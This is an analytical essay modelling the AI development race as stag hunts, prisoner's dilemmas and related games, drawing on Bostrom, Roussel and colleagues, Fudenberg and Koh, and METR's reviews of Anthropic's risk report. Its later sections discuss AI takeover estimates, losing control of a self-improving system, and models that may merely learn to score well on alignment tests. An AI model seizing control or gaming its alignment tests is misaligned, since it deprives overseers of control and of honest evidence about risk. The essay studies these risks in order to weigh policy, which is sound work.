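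Counting deaths gives a rough estimate of how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. At Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths, a decade's delay has to reduce the risk by about 12 points. At the present death rate of 170,000 a day, about 620 million people die in a decade, so the reduction has to be about 8 points. Both calculations overstate the case for speed, because they assume that AI would have prevented all of those deaths from the first day.

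In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same death rate to argue that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it immediately then gives them a longer expected life than never launching it if the chance that it kills everybody is below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

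The crossover formula gives the same answer: success adds 1,360 years and disaster takes away 40, so W/(W + |D|) is 1,360/1,400, or 97 percent. Papenhausen thought disaster could be 99 times as bad as winning is good, whereas in Bostrom's calculation winning is 34 times as good as disaster is bad. If everybody gets the medicine no matter who wins, L is about as high as W, and a mutual race also beats a permanent pause at any risk up to 97 percent.

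### How much danger a deadlock can survive

With less spectacular benefits, a deadlock is much more fragile. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −0.2 and disaster −9, and both risks are 2 percent. The payoffs are:

- T = 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80
- P = 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.21
- R = 0
- S = 0.98 × (−0.2) − 0.02 × 9 = −0.38

When the risk is below about 4.3 percent, racing is dominant and both players prefer the mutual race to the mutual pause. Between about 4.3 and 10 percent, P, the payoff from a mutual race, is below zero, and the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 percent, they are in a stag hunt.

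Whether the game is a deadlock also depends on how bad losing is. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the average prize in an even race is zero, and a mutual race can't beat a mutual pause however safe AI is. Andreessen calls a Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI and wants the West to win the race. But the more he fears that victory, the worse an even race looks to him compared with a pause that China also keeps. His fear is a reason to race if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but it weakens the case that the game is a deadlock.

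Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a related objection to people who call AI just another technology but also say that America must win the AI race. If AI is like electricity or the car, a country that falls behind can copy the leader and catch up. If losing the race would be irreversible, AI must be powerful enough that its makers should worry about controlling it.

A deadlock can also arise because enforcing a pause would do harm. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak told a panel in November 2026 that a ban on training AI would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Andreessen had made a similar objection. Somebody who agrees should score the mutual pause below zero. At a 5 percent risk, with losing at −1, a mutual race is worth −0.45, so a player who scores the pause at −0.5 is in a deadlock even without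 hoping for miracle cures.

Aguirre answers that only a handful of companies make the specialized chips, so governments could count and cap computing power through those companies. This would be much less intrusive than watching every computer, but it would miss advances that need little hardware.

### The dispute over benefits and danger

Aguirre says a pause need not sacrifice AI's benefits. He would still build "Tool AI", systems that can be extremely capable but never combine high autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. They could speed up medicine and science while people stayed in charge. Replying to a similar suggestion under his own post, Barnett argued that general-purpose agents are the most useful AI for the same reason they are dangerous. He said better medical research isn't enough on its own, because more spending on it in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners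 without industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction.

Bostrom's model suggests that this part of the dispute depends on whether narrower AI can produce effective treatments for ageing. If it can, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. The case for deadlock is therefore strongest if only superintelligence can produce those treatments.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence for the danger. Cars and aircraft became safer because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and the three say that language models have become more controllable in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and colleagues expect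 a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. That is reasonable if progress is gradual, but rapid self-improvement could make the period too short to learn much from.

The two sides also disagree about whose interests count. Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today. Barnett leaves out the distant future because he thinks nobody can predict it, and adds that AI that replaced humanity might build its own civilization. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and how much many living people care about them. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk. Counting future generations makes D far worse, so the game can stop being a deadlock even when the risk is low.

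Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, but he sums up their practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then be ready to pause briefly before they deploy it fully. They would learn most about safety during that pause, because they could test the actual system. He also warns that a pause could drive work underground or become a permanent ban.

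A player who would refuse a permanent halt might therefore welcome a short one. In the deadlock example, each player expects 0.21 from an immediate race. If a one-year joint pause cut the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent and an even race followed, each would expect 0.31, minus the loss from waiting. Barnett would presumably still refuse, because he doubts that a year's delay would reduce the risk even that much.

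## The case that the rivals are playing different games

In every game so far, both players rank the outcomes the same way. Real rivals may not, because one is ahead, one may think AI far more dangerous than the other does, and one may have more to fear from defeat. If their rankings differ, none of the standard games describes the race, and neither side can predict the outcome from its own payoffs alone.

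### A front-runner and a laggard

One model of unequal rivals comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the paper behind *The Selfish Moratorium*. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

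- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead. At parity it is zero.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a disaster would be, compared with the value of a safe win. Both states get −C.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the race is. When σ is small, even a short lead nearly guarantees victory.

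If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. If a state that paused wins, there is none.

Two of these terms mean something different in the running model. In the paper, W is the value of winning compared with a mutual pause, but in the running model it is the gap between winning and losing, so a W of 1 means that the loser gets nothing. "Pause" in the running model means taking full precautions, and a player who pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, which is closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's subtitle.

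Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was often around 5 percent, but between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. None of these figures measures the difference in risk between a race and a careful project, which is what the 15 percent represents.

If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is:

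P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

The front-runner wins with probability P, and the laggard with probability Q = 1 − P. With σ at 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the front-runner wins 88 percent of the time. If the laggard raced while the front-runner paused, it would gain 0.15 in capability, raising its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

### Four thresholds and four worlds

Each state pauses if C is above a threshold that depends on what the other state does. There are therefore four thresholds, two for each state. In the formulas, B is 0.15/σ.

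| Player | Pauses against a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner | (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))Q − 1 | (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)Q − 1 |
| Laggard | (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))P − 1 | (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)P − 1 |

The middle column determines whether a player is greedy and the right-hand column whether it is fearful, as defined earlier. A player's thresholds rise with its chance of losing an equal contest, because a player that would probably have won anyway gains little from extra speed. It therefore takes the prospect of a worse disaster to make the laggard stop than to make the front-runner stop.

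Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both rivals pause. In Trust, both may pause or both may race, as in a stag hunt. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

When W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the states are at parity, racing is the only equilibrium until C reaches about 1.6. The game is then a stag hunt until C reaches about 8.9, and a harmony game above that. At a C of 5, for example, each state gets 0.50 from a mutual pause and −0.33 from a mutual race. If only one state races, it gets 0.08 and the state that pauses gets −0.43.

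With a lead of 0.2, the front-runner now pauses whenever the laggard does, however mild the disaster, and once C passes about 1.35 it pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing against a paused front-runner until C reaches about 3.56. So between those two values the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, and above 3.56 both pause.

At a C of 2, for instance, the front-runner expects 0.51 if it pauses while the laggard races and 0.45 if both race. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard expects 0.21 from racing and 0.12 from pausing. When only the laggard races, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent, because the laggard wins 38 percent of the time and 15 percent of its wins end in disaster. If both raced, the chance would be 15 percent.

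The stag hunt has vanished because it needs two players who will each pause only if the other does. The laggard would still race if the front-runner did, up to a C of about 16, but a front-runner with this lead doesn't need reassurance before it pauses. Under the formulas, the stag hunt disappears at a lead of about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 a racer gains in speed. So trust is a problem mainly for rivals close enough to overtake each other.

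In subversion, as in chicken, one side races while the other holds back. But in chicken each player would like to be the one that races, whereas in subversion the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard pauses too, so the laggard doesn't have to frighten it into pausing. When the leader slows down for safety, it gives the laggard an opening. The roles are reversed in a pause from behind, where a laggard with little hope of winning gives way to a leader that keeps going.

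### What moves the lines

If the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater, all the relevant thresholds fall, so a milder disaster is enough to make the players stop.

| W | σ | At parity, racing is the only equilibrium if C is below | At parity, harmony if C is above | With a lead of 0.2, only the laggard races if C is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.35 and 3.56 |
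| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 0.65 and 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.70 and 1.57 |

The effect of W suggests that a front-runner could persuade the laggard to stop by offering compensation. With a lead of 0.2 and a C of 2, the laggard pauses if W is below about 0.66, so a believable promise worth roughly a third of the value of winning would be enough. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact of this kind, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

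When uncertainty (σ) is higher, luck decides more of the race, so extra speed improves a state's odds of winning by less but brings the same danger. In the model, σ measures uncertainty about which of the two states will succeed. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the states always succeeds.

They don't let W go above 1, so losing without a disaster never scores below zero. Anyone who fears defeat as Aschenbrenner does would reject that limit, but the algebra also works with a larger W. The running model's usual values (1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster) correspond to a W of 2 and a C of 9. With that W, racing is the only equilibrium at parity until C reaches about 4.2. A C of 9 is well above that, so the game is a stag hunt, as it is in the running model at a risk of 15 percent.

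A more serious problem is that the model uses the same 15 percent for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If racing gave the same speed with only a 5 percent risk, the point at which the race becomes a stag hunt at parity would move from a C of 1.6 to one of 6.8. Anyone who thinks that cutting corners adds a lot of speed and little danger will find the model far less encouraging than its graphs suggest.

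Roussel and colleagues list several other limits of their model. The game has a single round and no option to continue more carefully. It ends when one side succeeds, although in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. Each state is a single actor, whereas an American government has to think about the next election. The model also assumes that there are only two players, who see the same danger and know how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a moratorium harder and uncertainty about the gap to make it easier.

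### A leader that waits

Pausing can look much less foolish for the front-runner when the game is played over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

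The firms can race, or they can do what the paper calls pacing. In pacing, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader holds back if waiting is worth its while. If they draw level close enough to the threshold, they then advance together no faster than safety allows. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, the results are:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing and racing is an equilibrium.
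- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster progress on safety lowers both.

A leader that pauses while the laggard races is the losing side of Subversion, but in this model the pause may be a first step towards cooperation. The laggard adds no danger as it catches up, because danger depends only on the most capable system. But the leader gives up its advantage, which is worthwhile only if the laggard will slow down once it draws level. In one example where the laggard would keep racing, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396 if it waits and 0.3448 if it races at once. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader doesn't wait at all.

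The two models differ over whether a laggard can jump ahead and cause the disaster itself or must first draw level, where the leader can see it and respond. Self-improvement makes the jump more plausible, since a laggard that crossed the threshold first could quickly pass a leader that had paused.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose both sides have the running model's usual values but disagree about the risk. One puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, and each thinks it is the same whether one side races or both do. The confident side then has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, while the worried side has those of a stag hunt. The confident side's payoff comes first in each cell.

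| | The worried side pauses | The worried side races |
|---|---|---|
| The confident side pauses | 0, 0 | −1.40, −1.00 |
| The confident side races | 0.50, −2.60 | −0.45, −1.80 |

The confident side races whatever its rival does. The worried side would pause if its rival did, but against a rival that races, it gets −1.80 from racing and −2.60 from pausing. It therefore races too, and mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

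Two suspicious players in an ordinary stag hunt can cooperate once they learn that their suspicion is mistaken. If one rival is playing a prisoner's dilemma, though, it will race whatever the other does, so the other side's suspicion is correct and talking will only confirm it. The stag hunt player then races too, even though both sides rank this outcome below a mutual pause. Both would therefore accept an agreement that somebody could enforce.

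A lead can produce the same mixture without disagreement. In the Leuven model, with a lead of 0.2 and C below 1.35, the front-runner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races either way. That is why Roussel and colleagues note that their Preemption world includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it.

Rivals can also be in different games because one minds losing more than the other. If the risk is 5 percent with one racer and 12 percent with two, a player who values losing at −0.2 is in a game of chicken, and one who values it at −1 is in a prisoner's dilemma. If those two meet, the player who minds losing less holds back and the other races alone.

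Often a player won't know which kind of rival it has. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that would each like to stop if the other did, but each fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Their results depend on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. With their illustrative numbers, and an average delay of two periods before a firm notices that its rival has stopped, the formulas give these ranges:

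- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above about 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for firms that are willing to stop, though each may wait for a while in the hope that the other stops first.

The firms need so little trust because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing on. If the gain from stopping were smaller, they would need more trust.

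Players can also disagree about whose AI is dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which each side thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. Suppose the real risk is 20 percent whoever wins, which makes the race a stag hunt, but each side believes that its own AI carries a risk of only 5 percent. Each side then values racing alone at 0.50, a mutual race at −1.05 and letting the rival race alone at −2.60. Both sides therefore mistake the stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and act accordingly.

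According to that paper, the people who worry most about disaster have the strongest incentive to race, because the worse the disaster, the more it matters to keep the AI out of careless hands. This is true only if the alternative to racing is letting the rival win. If disaster is worth −30 instead of −9, racing alone is worth −0.55 even to somebody who trusts his own laboratory, so he would prefer a mutual pause. The paper's threshold doesn't account for this because it compares only leading with following.

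Persuading the confident side of the danger would help, because both sides would then be playing a stag hunt. But warnings can backfire. In a numerical example from *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), public warnings reduce the risk of an accident when the private return from pursuing the technology is below 4.95 on the paper's scale, and increase it when the return is higher. At a return of 4, adding a confidential channel for warnings cuts the rate at which a public warning leads to pursuit of the technology from 61 to 8 percent.

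### One confident laboratory among a hundred

The more laboratories there are, the more likely it is that at least one will take a step the others consider too dangerous. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one thinks it is safe, the 99 can't stop the one by holding back themselves. Laboratories are bound to disagree about when to stop, because most small improvements in AI pay off and nobody knows which step will be the disastrous one. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with two laboratories, 40 percent with ten and over 99 percent with a hundred.

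Even laboratories that agree about the danger need to trust each other more when there are more of them. In the running model's stag hunt, with both risks at 20 percent, a player should pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If it instead has nine rivals who decide independently, and a single racer spoils the pause while the payoffs are the same as with one rival, it has to be about 91 percent sure that each will pause.

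But a pause is possible even with many firms. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their result for two firms extends to any number if every firm can immediately see who has stopped. Once the technology is dangerous enough, the last firm still developing it would prefer to stop. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can stop without being left behind, and the same reasoning applies to each firm before it. The argument fails if the last firm would be happy to race alone. The one laboratory's confidence therefore prevents the pause, and any of the other 99 would have the same trouble if that laboratory were its only rival.

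That laboratory must also be able to win. In the Leuven model with σ at 0.1, a racer that starts 0.5 behind a single paused front-runner has only a 3 percent chance of winning. But a long halt would give the racer time to catch up, and the 99 would eventually need a government to restrain it.

Having more firms can also make a race worse because, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. The whole industry then moves faster and the danger rises. Two governments that each controlled a single national project would avoid this problem and that of the lone dissenter, but they could still disagree with each other.

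### What rivals know about each other

A player's position in the race affects its behaviour only through its beliefs about that position. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowing everyone's capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but in that model the team with the highest score always won. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck. In its model, two states again trade safety for speed, and a number called decisiveness sets how reliably the better performer wins. Decisiveness is the inverse of the Leuven σ, so σ values of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to decisiveness values of 10 and 5.

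Publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, because the laggard can't catch up by cutting corners and the leader doesn't need to cut them. But if they learn that they are nearly level, they cut a great many corners. In the main example, where each state thinks the other's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The two values of σ used earlier are on either side of this threshold. If self-improvement makes even a small lead decisive, it pushes the race towards the range where public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy.

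The states in the model can't leave the race or make an agreement, so the model is not an argument against inspecting a pause. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role where agreements are possible, because each side can then hold back only if the other does.

The risk that the loser's AI causes a disaster also has a different effect in this model. In the argument for harmony, that risk gave a player a reason to stay out of a rival's race. Here states can't stay out, and the risk leads them to take less care, because each state's precautions now protect against only part of the danger. Similarly, if one side minds disaster less, it takes less care, and a more careful rival responds by taking less care too.

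The best historical case in the paper is the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and back down. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States discovered that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case is only a loose test of the model, because the danger was a build-up of weapons rather than an accident in development, but it does show a leader racing because it believed it was behind.

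States that can see how far behind they are have often behaved differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Argentina and Brazil, which were technically able to build nuclear weapons but accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them develop peaceful nuclear technology with help from others. North Korea was also far behind but built the bomb anyway, and they attribute this to its much greater hostility towards its rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar result in theory. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

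## Does winning alone beat mutual restraint?

Suppose one side knows its rival has stopped. If racing on alone is still worth more to it than joining the pause, T is greater than R, as in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. If joining the pause is worth more, the game is a stag hunt or harmony. Which is worth more depends on how much the racer would gain by winning, how likely it is to lose control of its AI, and how bad that would be compared with the gain.

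### How long a lead would last

In the running model, a racer that crosses the self-improvement threshold first and keeps control of its AI gets the full prize, W. This assumes that crossing first settles the contest for good. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one big enough to take over the world. Aschenbrenner expected one because he thought automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years.

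In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They write that people who expect one seem to imagine a level of capability at which AI suddenly defeats everything below it, including AI just one level down. A decisive advantage may require a much bigger gap. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose best system is at level 15, but not one whose best system is at level 29. They also cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having many weapons such as drones, which must be manufactured, and that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly.

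A laggard can try to sabotage the leader, and they think it has two other ways to keep the gap small:

- **Copying.** If computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pulling ahead. A laggard can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a method known as distillation.
- **Theft.** On a five-level scale of computer security, only the top level keeps out a determined and well-funded state. Most estimates put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they couldn't reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes.

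Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that none of this is conclusive, because AI might help companies tighten their security and better algorithms might let a leader widen its lead.

Copying works less well for a player that has paused. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and then doubles its pace while its rival does nothing. Measured at the old pace, the leader is five months ahead if the rival notices after one month, and 27 months ahead if it notices after a year. The gain from racing alone therefore depends heavily on how soon the rival finds out.

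Theft could erase even a 27-month lead in a day. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. Otherwise, he worries, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion. But stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to run it, and if Parrack is right about America's advantage in computing power, China could run far fewer copies of a stolen system than America could.

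Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their case in a series of payoff tables. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They lower P to 1 because a race is dangerous, then lower T to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. T now equals R, and they conclude that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. With these numbers, racing is as good as pausing if the rival pauses and better if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will pause is a reason to race.

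Their argument is stronger than their table, though. They subtract the danger of disaster from P but not from T, even though a lone racer can also lose control. Any allowance for that danger pushes T below R.

### What faster research does to a lead

The best current evidence about self-improvement comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further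 acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The research group Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of the four measures it tried. The cause there seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and a new kind of model like this can speed up progress without any self-improvement.

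The effect on individual researchers may be much larger than a doubling. In July, Kwa (2026) had looked at the amount of code that Anthropic's staff were adding each day, which was eight times what it had been in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's later result:

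1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. She settles on about ten times, and calls this very uncertain.

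Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the gains compound, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

One company's fast pace doesn't by itself produce a long lead. Suppose a company that is three months ahead doubles its speed, and its rival does the same six months later. The gap grows to nine months of progress at the old pace, but the rival can now cover that in four and a half months, so the lead has grown by only six weeks. For the lead to become decisive, each speed-up must bring the next one sooner, and the leader must reach each one well before its rivals.

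So far rivals have usually caught up quickly. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, in January 2025. Parrack's estimate of the American research lead also supports this. But comparisons of public models can mislead, and the true gap could be larger or smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have stronger models they haven't released and run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that part of its lead comes from ideas a rival could learn.

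Winning is worth less if the lead may not last. With the usual values, racing alone beats a mutual pause at any risk below 10 percent. If the lead has only an even chance of lasting, and a winner who loses it is no better off than after a pause, W falls by half and the limit drops to about 5 percent. If the chance is one in four, the limit is under 3 percent.

However, not all doubts about the prize support the pause. Katzke and Futerman argued that a larger prize comes with a larger risk of losing control. A smaller prize may also come with a smaller risk, because AI too weak to conquer a rival may also be too weak to escape its makers.

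### How likely the winner is to lose control

T depends on p1, the risk with a single racer. Several well-known figures look like estimates of p1 but measure something else.

Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in October 2025. The median researcher again put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. These experts' estimates concern AI in general. They cover futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, which pulls the figure below p1, and futures in which many companies race to build it, which may push the figure above p1. Roussel and colleagues also cite an earlier survey whose respondents gave "bad" and "extremely bad" outcomes a combined probability of 31 percent, but a bad outcome can fall far short of the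 disaster in the running model.

Other estimates concern particular AI systems. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its current models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

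That verdict is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is little evidence about p1. If models are safe because they are weak, self-improvement removes that protection. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report. The company could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

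In November METR reviewed the same report's section on the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the risk may not stay low for long.

Better tests would help only up to a point. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a more powerful AI would try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

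Christiano is much more worried. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, and in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and even a president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His three-year estimate is near 50 percent and assumes that the laboratories take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

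These figures combine the chance that somebody builds such an AI with the chance that it takes over. We can roughly separate the two. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. If a takeover requires such a system, a 10 percent chance of takeover means that the system, once built, has about a 30 percent chance of taking over. Christiano didn't make this calculation, and the result may be too low, since an AI built late in the year might not act until the next. But he was describing an industry in which several companies are racing, so 30 percent is closer to p2 than to p1.

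He also thinks no single current alignment method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But developers can combine methods, and they hope AI will find better ones during the intelligence explosion, so this doesn't put p1 above 50 percent.

As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a lone racer has time to take precautions, so its risk, p1, might be well below anything the industry faces now. But a developer that secretly breaks a pause can't spend months on testing, because it has to finish before the others notice, and it can't ask outsiders to check its work. So the temptation to cheat is weaker than an estimate of p1 for a careful lone developer would suggest.

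### How bad disaster is compared with winning

Even with an exact figure for p1, the answer depends on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is. At a risk of 5 percent, racing alone beats a mutual pause unless disaster is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 30 percent, the pause is better once disaster is more than about 2.3 times as bad.

That ratio, |D|/W, depends on what a player expects to follow a mutual pause, because gains and losses in the running model are relative to that outcome. Suppose disaster is worth 0 and a safe victory 100. If a player values the pause at 90, winning adds only 10 and disaster takes away 90, so disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the pause is worth 50, the gain and the loss are equal, and if it is worth 10, winning is nine times as good as disaster is bad. Racing alone beats a mutual pause when the chance of keeping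 control, as a percentage, is higher than the value of the pause on this scale. Papenhausen's view that disaster could be 99 times as bad as winning is good amounts to valuing the pause at 99.

Different zero points can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Roussel and colleagues put zero at a safe but total defeat, and both sides in their model have an even chance of winning if they pause. The pause is therefore worth 0.5. Compared with pausing, winning adds 0.5 and a disaster scored at -5 takes away 5.5, which gives a ratio of 11 on the running model's scale.

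One objection to a high ratio is that a disaster would kill the people now alive, while the winner might gain the resources of whole galaxies to use according to its own values, so W could be as large as |D| or larger. But extinction would destroy that vast future too. If humanity could still reach it after a pause, the winner gains only the difference between getting there now on its own terms and getting there later on shared terms. Suppose a leader thinks humanity has an 80 percent chance of reaching the vast future after a pause and values a shared version at three quarters of his own. The pause is then worth 60 percent as much as winning, the ratio is 1.5, and he would race alone at any risk of disaster below 40 percent. The objection is strongest for people who think a pause would become permanent or who can't bear to share the result.

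A longer life is a more personal motive. Bostrom's 97 percent limit on acceptable risk shows how powerful it can be, but that limit comes from comparing superintelligence with a permanent pause. The limit is lower if the pause is temporary. Suppose five years of research would make superintelligence safe, and a leader has a 95 percent chance of living that long. By waiting, he keeps 95 percent of his chance at a very long life, so he should race only if the risk is below about 5 percent. If he has only an even chance of outliving the pause, the limit is 50 percent.

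An ageing leader who wants to live for centuries can therefore support a short pause for selfish reasons, as long as he believes it will end and researchers will use the time well. Papenhausen doubted that many officials take life extension into account, but few plan for human extinction either. Both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously, so a politician who comes to believe in the danger is likely to notice the possibility of a much longer life as well.

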